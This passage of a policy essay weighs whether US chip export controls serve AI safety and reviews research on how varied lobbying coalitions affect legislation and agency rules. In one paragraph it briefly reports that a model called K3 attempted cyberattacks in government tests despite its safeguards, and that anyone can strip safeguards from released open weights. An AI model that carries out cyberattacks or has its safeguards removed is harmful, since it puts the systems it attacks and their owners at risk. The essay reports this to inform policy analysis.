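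The argument is stronger for misuse, because several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. K3 attempted cyberattacks in the government tests despite its safeguards, and it completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The British testers estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. If chip controls lengthen that gap, defenders have more time to use the stronger closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers can download something comparable. But controls don't affect access to models that are already public, and American companies can publish weights as well.

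Supporters also expect controls to keep the number of leading developers small, which should make those developers easier to regulate. Whether this helps depends on the risk. Some risks, such as loss of control, may appear first in the most capable models, so it matters which companies lead. Others, such as help with hacking, appear once a model reaches a certain level of ability, which developers who are seven months behind will still reach after that delay.

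### The race and the bargaining table

Some people who want an international pause in AI development think chip controls make one harder to negotiate. Chinese leaders see the controls as an attempt to keep their country behind, and trust Washington less as a result. Successful controls would also widen the lead that the United States would have to give up under an agreement that set the same limit for both countries. Supporters of the controls answer that China has little reason to accept limits unless it gets something in return, and that access to chips is one of the few things it badly wants.

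In 2025 and 2026 the United States and China did bargain over export controls, but mostly as part of trade negotiations. China threatened to restrict exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and motors. As part of a truce, Washington suspended for a year a rule extending its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told Taipei Times (2025) that Chinese threats had "gotten the US to back off". According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said the United States had to resume Nvidia sales to get rare earths moving again.

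The Beijing summit in May 2026 left AI chip restrictions unresolved, according to BOFIT's *Trump-Xi summit in Beijing yields modest results* (2026). But a contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* credited the summit with starting to build institutions to deal with the two countries' mutual vulnerabilities. The strictest chip controls were still in force and had not made such talks impossible. This is weak evidence about a pause, which would require far more of both governments.

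The AI OVERWATCH Act's 18-month ban would prevent the president from trading the most advanced chips to China for soybean purchases or rare earths. It would also prevent him from quickly offering them in return for Chinese limits on dangerous models, because Congress would have to lift the ban first, and members who had voted to keep chips from the Chinese military might refuse.

### Chip controls compared with frontier safety rules

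Chip controls can affect developers that American regulators cannot inspect. California can fine a company for breaking its own safety plan, but it has little power over a developer in Beijing that gives its model away. Controls also don't require anyone to judge whether a model is safe. Counting chips is much easier than auditing a company's precautions, although the resulting chip shortage affects careful and careless developers alike.

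Frontier safety rules apply to the leading developers, and in Epoch AI's index, American developers have built every leading model since 2023. If one of them loses control of a model, restrictions on Chinese chip purchases will not help, but an outside audit or a power to suspend the model might. Safety rules could also protect the lead that chip controls are meant to preserve. A company that steals a finished model's weights needs no chips to train it, so security rules would close a route that export controls leave open. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends a similar combination, with limits on training, cloud access and the queries users can run.

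How much political capital a safety group should use on chip controls depends on how much it values the delay. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that its work would raise a chip bill's chance of passing by three percentage points, or a frontier safety law's by two. If the safety law is worth 10 units, working on it is worth 0.2 units, so working on the chip bill is better only if that bill is worth more than about 6.7 units. An advocate who mainly fears that criminals will download a powerful hacking model might value the bill that highly. To someone who mainly fears that an American company will lose control of its own system, the bill is worth almost nothing, and it could have negative value if that company gets more chips as a result.

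## Statistical studies of lobbying coalitions

Six campaigns are too few to show how much a broad coalition usually helps, because each had its own opponents, deadlines and luck. Political scientists have looked for general patterns in samples of dozens of issues or thousands of bills. The data in the studies described here end in 2020 or earlier, so they include no frontier AI bills.

The studies also measure different kinds of success. An advocate may want a committee to take up a bill, a legislature to pass it, or the final text to contain a particular clause. SB 1047 passed California's legislature but didn't become law. Health reform became law without the public option that HCAN campaigned for. A coalition might therefore help get a bill onto an agenda but have little influence afterwards.

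### How often lobbying changes policy

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 issues before the US federal government for about four years each. To avoid choosing only well-known issues, they drew organisations at random from lobbying registrations between 1999 and 2002, giving busier ones a higher chance of selection. They then asked a lobbyist at each which issue he or she had worked on most recently.

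After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues, and after four years it still had not changed on 58. When policy did change, the change was usually significant (27 issues) rather than modest (13 issues). Change was also slow. On 62 of the issues, advocates had been active before the study began and were still active two years later. Leicht expects the next policy window for AI to last less than a year, so a group that starts a new campaign in 2027 will probably need more than one window.

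Baumgartner and colleagues treated everyone who wanted the same outcome as one "side", whether or not they worked together. The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52% of the issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won on 47%. The number of advocates on a side was also only weakly correlated with its success (about 0.1, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and this could easily have been due to chance. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

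Rich organisations tend to attract rich opponents, and only 19 issues had a very lopsided contest. Defenders of existing policy won six of the seven issues where they had a large advantage in resources, while challengers with a similar advantage got a change on only five of twelve. Moving a side from the 20th to the 80th percentile of relative resources raised a defender's estimated chance of success over two years from 76% to 94%, and a challenger's from 17% to 32%. By the end of four years, the challengers' benefit had disappeared.

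The White House made a bigger difference than money. Defenders had an estimated 88% chance of keeping policy as it was for two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance when it was. By that standard, the alliance against the moratorium on state AI laws did unusually well in 2025, although Trump's silence on the last night helped. For challengers, the chance of any change fell from 24% to 6% when the administration opposed them. The GAIN AI Act's failure fits that pattern.

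A broad coalition with a single demand can still fail. In 1999 telephone companies began a campaign to abolish a 3% federal tax on phone bills, which dated from the Spanish-American War. They recruited consumer groups and Mexican-American organisations, whose members often made expensive long-distance calls, and paid for the whole campaign themselves. Nearly 100 groups supported the repeal and nobody organised against it. The House passed it with only two votes against, but Senate leaders had other priorities. By the next Congress the budget surplus was gone, and there was no longer any chance of a tax cut. The same combination of varied members and a single demand worked against the AI moratorium, but blocking the moratorium didn't require the Senate to find time for a new law.

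The main weakness of this research for the present question is that it counts groups that wanted the same thing as one side, whether or not they worked together, so the results cannot show what cooperation adds. The statistical models also explain little about why challengers win. In a review of the book, Yackee (2010) admired it but wanted to know more about what determines policy change.

### Varied support in committee

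Most bills in Congress never leave committee. In *Prioritized Interests*, Lorenz (2017) studied which ones advance, using the public positions organisations took on more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. He counted a bill as successful if a committee in its original chamber held a markup (a meeting to amend the text) or sent the bill to the full chamber. He later published a version of this work in the *Journal of Politics*.

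To measure variety, Lorenz sorted the organisations into 430 industries and causes, so three drug companies count as one interest, while an insurer, a doctors' association and a patients' group count as three. He then subtracted the number of interests opposing each bill from the number supporting it. An increase of about 18 in this difference, from one standard deviation below the average to one above it, was associated with a modest 9.3% increase in a bill's chance of committee consideration.

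Once Lorenz allowed for the variety of interests, bills with a larger surplus of supporters over opponents were less likely to be considered. Campaign contributions had no reliable effect. Leaving contributions aside, his estimates imply that when a bill's supporters already outnumber its opponents, one more supporter from an interest already represented is associated with about 1% lower odds of consideration, while one from a new interest is associated with about 2% higher odds.

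So an AI safety group might have something to offer on a child safety bill, since, unlike another parents' group, it would probably add a cause that nobody else in the coalition represents. But a 2% improvement in the odds is little to offer in exchange for a clause on frontier models.

Lorenz thinks committee chairs take varied support as a sign that a bill can pass, because committee time is scarce and they would rather not use it on a bill that will fail later. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, he explains that this sign is more valuable when different parties control Congress and the White House, because a bill then has to satisfy a wider range of politicians. He finds a stronger association in those periods, and also for bills sponsored by the majority party. From January 2027 a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president, so varied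 support may help a Democratic sponsor more than it would have in 2025.

These results depend on records from MapLight, a nonprofit that covered only about a fifth of the bills introduced and favoured prominent ones, so they may not hold for obscure bills. They also cover bills only through the committee stage, not close votes on the Senate floor.

*Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?* (Cohen, Struthers and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test in California, with much larger apparent effects. It examined 1,914 Assembly bills from 2001 to 2020 in areas affected by climate change, such as water, energy and farming. Organisations can send a committee a letter supporting or opposing a bill, and the committee's staff list them in a public analysis. The study focused mainly on letters from groups that rarely lobby.

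They scored each bill on the number and variety of its supporters. They measured variety by the "effective number" of types of organisation, *N* = 1/Σ*p*², where *p* is each type's share of the letters. If six of ten letters come from conventional energy companies and the other four come from four other types, *N* is 1/(0.6² + 4 × 0.1²), or 2.5. If the ten letters were split evenly among the five types, *N* would be 5. The final score combines *N* with the number of supporters who were not major lobbyists, and gives less weight to each additional letter.

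With other factors held at their averages, a bill with a score of 0 had a 52% chance of getting through committee, and a bill with a score of 7 had an 84% chance. A score of 0 means that nobody wrote in support, so these figures compare bills with no letters to bills with many, rather than uniform coalitions to varied ones. One bill scored about 7 with 51 letters from rather similar groups, and another did so with 23 letters from a wider range. Cohen and colleagues also tested variety separately from the number of letters and still found a strong association, though bills with no supporters remained at the bottom of that scale.

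The benefit disappeared when ten or more major lobbyists also wrote in support. A small group's letter therefore seems to matter most when major lobbyists are absent. The researchers could not tell whether the letter writers had coordinated, and they suggest that close coordination may not be necessary. That is encouraging for Leicht's plan for several independent safety organisations, which could support the same bill without sharing a strategy.

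Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they knew which bills lobbyists had worked on but not which side the lobbyists were on. They also found that heavily lobbied bills almost never get out of committee, but their method could make lobbying look more harmful than it was. They counted lobbying on a successful bill only until it left committee, but counted all the lobbying on a failed one.

### Crowded issues and quiet ones

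A varied membership can also hurt a coalition. *When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) compared 122 coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It measured success by whether a coalition got the policy it wanted, which is closer to what advocates care about than whether it got a committee's attention. More varied coalitions were significantly more successful on issues that many lobbyists were working on, but less successful than coalitions of similar groups on issues with few lobbyists.

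Junk's explanation is that policymakers worry about a backlash if they decide a crowded issue without broad support. Outside pressure also gives coalition members a reason to settle their differences. On a quiet issue, a mixed coalition is still hard to hold together but brings its members less benefit.

In Junk's theory, the attention that matters is that of lobbyists, which can differ greatly from that of voters. AI ranked low among voters' concerns, but thousands of registered lobbyists were working on it. By Junk's measure it was probably a crowded issue, so a coalition with varied members should have had an advantage. A single technical clause is harder to classify. The FRONTIER Act attracted dozens of organisations, but probably only a few had a lobbyist who cared about the rules for revoking an auditor's licence.

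The finding about quiet issues offers some support for Leicht's interest in "Secret Congress". A few like-minded groups may do better with an obscure measure if they don't turn it into a campaign. The refrigerants law is a counterexample, since it passed quietly with support from both environmental groups and the US Chamber of Commerce. It doesn't refute the average finding, but it shows that mixed alliances can succeed on quiet issues when every member expects to benefit.

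Fifty issues is a small sample to divide among five countries and different levels of attention. The European governments in the sample also make laws differently from the United States. In a country where the cabinet normally commands a majority in parliament, a coalition may mainly need to persuade ministers, while an American coalition usually needs the support of 60 senators.

### Agency rules and the content of decisions

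Laws often leave the details to government agencies. In the United States, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and then issues a final version, so researchers can compare what a coalition recommended with what the agency decided. They can learn more about the content of policy from this comparison than from counting bills.

Nelson and Yackee (2012) found that coalitions influenced federal rules when their members agreed on a position and could supply technical information. In *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, Dwidar (2021) analysed comments that organisations co-signed on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions that combined different kinds of organisation, but not those from bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions.

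The result on bipartisanship, for example, does not carry over to Congress, because a senator usually needs votes from both parties to pass a law, while an agency official can issue a rule without them.

An agency also works within a law that Congress has already passed, so nobody can threaten to defeat the whole law unless the agency drops a particular recommendation. Leicht's worry about the final days of negotiation doesn't apply in the same way, and a small group with technical knowledge may have more influence. If the Chip Security Act becomes law, for example, AI safety groups could comment on the location-checking requirements together with chip security engineers and companies that would have to comply.

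Groups can also lobby the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews many important rules before they take effect. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied more than 1,500 regulations that went through this review and found that lobbying was associated with changes to the rules. They had expected lobbying to be especially influential when the groups agreed with each other. However, a rule can change without giving every group that lobbied for a change what it wanted, and an agency may adopt a coalition's recommendation because its officials already wanted to.

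A bill's chances of passing can differ greatly from those of a provision within it, as a case from Baumgartner and colleagues shows. Around 2000, AIDS and human rights groups wanted to let manufacturers produce cheap generic drugs for Africa without paying the companies that held the patents. Congress removed the provision from a trade bill that was likely to pass, much as Leicht predicts for a frontier safety clause. President Clinton then put it into effect by executive order. The groups had fewer resources than the drug companies, but the president agreed with them and could act without Congress.

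### When coalitions form around likely winners

All these studies have a selection problem, because organisations choose which campaigns to join. If they prefer bills that are already likely to pass, varied coalitions will succeed more often even if they contribute nothing.

In a hypothetical example, a legislature is considering 200 bills. Of these, 100 are promising and have a 70% chance of getting through committee, and the other 100 are weak and have a 20% chance. Coalitions have no effect on these chances, but varied coalitions form behind 60 of the promising bills and 20 of the weak ones.

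| | Promising bills | Weak bills | Expected to get through committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a varied coalition | 60 | 20 | 42 + 4 = 46 of 80, or 57.5% |
| Without one | 40 | 80 | 28 + 16 = 44 of 120, or about 37% |

A researcher who compared the two rows would find a gap of about 21 percentage points, due entirely to the groups' choices. That gap is more than twice the association Lorenz found in Congress. Controlling for what made a bill promising could remove the gap, but much of that information is private, such as a committee chair telling one lobbyist that she likes the bill.

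There is good reason to think groups commit more to efforts they expect to succeed. In *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, Heaney and Leifeld argue that members may put more into a bipartisan coalition if they see its bipartisanship as a sign that it will succeed. Baumgartner and colleagues similarly argue that advocates decide how much money to commit partly based on their chances. The conservative groups that wrote to House leaders in support of the chip bills may be an example, since the bills were already doing well.

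Coalition work places burdens on each member, according to Lorenz, who cites Hojnacki's (1997) study of when interest groups join alliances and when they work alone. A group that expects to lose may stay out of a coalition to avoid those burdens. If it does, its campaign never appears among the failed coalitions in a sample like Junk's, which makes coalitions look more successful than they are.

A bill's success can also produce its coalition. Lorenz notes earlier research by Grossmann and Pyle, who found that bills attract more lobbying groups as they advance. He controlled for the total number of groups on each bill, the sponsor's party and committee position, and the number of cosponsors. He had to assume that groups that joined later did not consistently add new kinds of supporters. This seems reasonable for many bills, but the sponsor of an advancing bill may well seek out a union or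 a church group to add to the list.

The bias can also make varied coalitions look less effective than they are. Phinney, whose work Lorenz also uses, found that such coalitions are more likely to form on prominent, closely contested issues with uncertain consequences. If groups save these coalitions for the hardest fights, the coalitions will lose more often than single industries running easy campaigns, even if they help a lot. The alliance against the AI moratorium, for example, would not have formed if the moratorium had had no chance of passing.

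No statistical control can fully solve this problem. The ideal experiment would randomly assign varied coalitions to bills, but no advocate would agree to that. Until someone finds a substitute, it is safer to read Lorenz's 9.3% as describing which bills get attention than as predicting how much a group would gain by recruiting more allies.

### Members, demands and the small partner

Most of the evidence concerns membership breadth (the variety of a proposal's supporters), and much less concerns agenda breadth (the number of their demands). Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz come closest to studying the demands themselves. They estimated how moderate or partisan 1,007 bills in Congress were, and found that moderate bills advanced further. This doesn't measure agenda breadth, because a moderate bill can contain any number of demands.

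| Study | Outcome measured | Feature studied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumgartner and colleagues | Whether a side got the policy it wanted | Number of supporters | Almost no relationship |
| Lorenz | Committee consideration in Congress | Variety of supporters | Modestly positive |
| Cohen and colleagues | Committee passage in California | Number and variety of letter writers | Positive, unless many major lobbyists also wrote |
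| Junk | Whether a coalition got the policy it wanted | Variety of members | Positive on crowded issues, negative on quiet ones |
| Dwidar | Agencies' response to recommendations | Variety of members | Positive for different kinds of organisation |
| Crosson and colleagues | Progress of bills in Congress | How moderate the proposal is | Moderate bills advanced further |

Bills that cover many subjects attract many kinds of supporters, so some of the apparent benefit of varied members could come from varied demands. Cohen and colleagues partly checked for this by repeating their analysis on the 1,407 bills that had gone to only one relevant committee, and the results were almost the same. Varied support therefore seems to help even when a bill is fairly narrow. This is some evidence for persuading different groups to support one demand, as the chip campaigners did, but it is weak evidence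 about the effect of adding each group's own demand to the bill.

For a small group, the kind of ally may matter more than the number of allies. Baumgartner and colleagues found that business won nine of the 11 issues on which it opposed unions. On 16 other issues, business alone faced citizen groups allied with either unions or professional associations. Business won nine and the citizen groups won seven. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they suggest that a citizen group adds something a union lacks. An AI safety group might be useful to a union for the same reason, provided that legislators see it as an independent voice rather than part of the union's campaign.

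When an issue is unfamiliar, legislators may also not know whom a group represents. The California results rest partly on the idea that legislators learn from letters about constituencies they would otherwise overlook. A farming association or a local environmental group clearly has a constituency, but a think tank worried about loss of control may not. Such a think tank could count as a new interest in Lorenz's data without reassuring any senators about their voters. Technical expertise is a better substitute for a constituency in agency rulemaking, where officials need to know whether a requirement will work.

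At most, these studies measure whether a whole side or coalition got what it wanted. None tracks a minor partner's clause from the first draft to the final law, so they cannot show how often larger members give up a smaller member's demand, which is the main point of disagreement between Leicht and his opponents. They also don't show whether adding allies raises or lowers the clause's overall chance of becoming law.

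California's legislative records would be a good source of data. Committee analyses list each bill's supporters at several stages, and the state publishes successive versions of the text. A researcher could identify what each group first asked for, check which provisions were removed, and see whether the group's allies kept supporting the bill without them. SB 53, which lost its audit requirement in amendments, would be an easy bill to start with.
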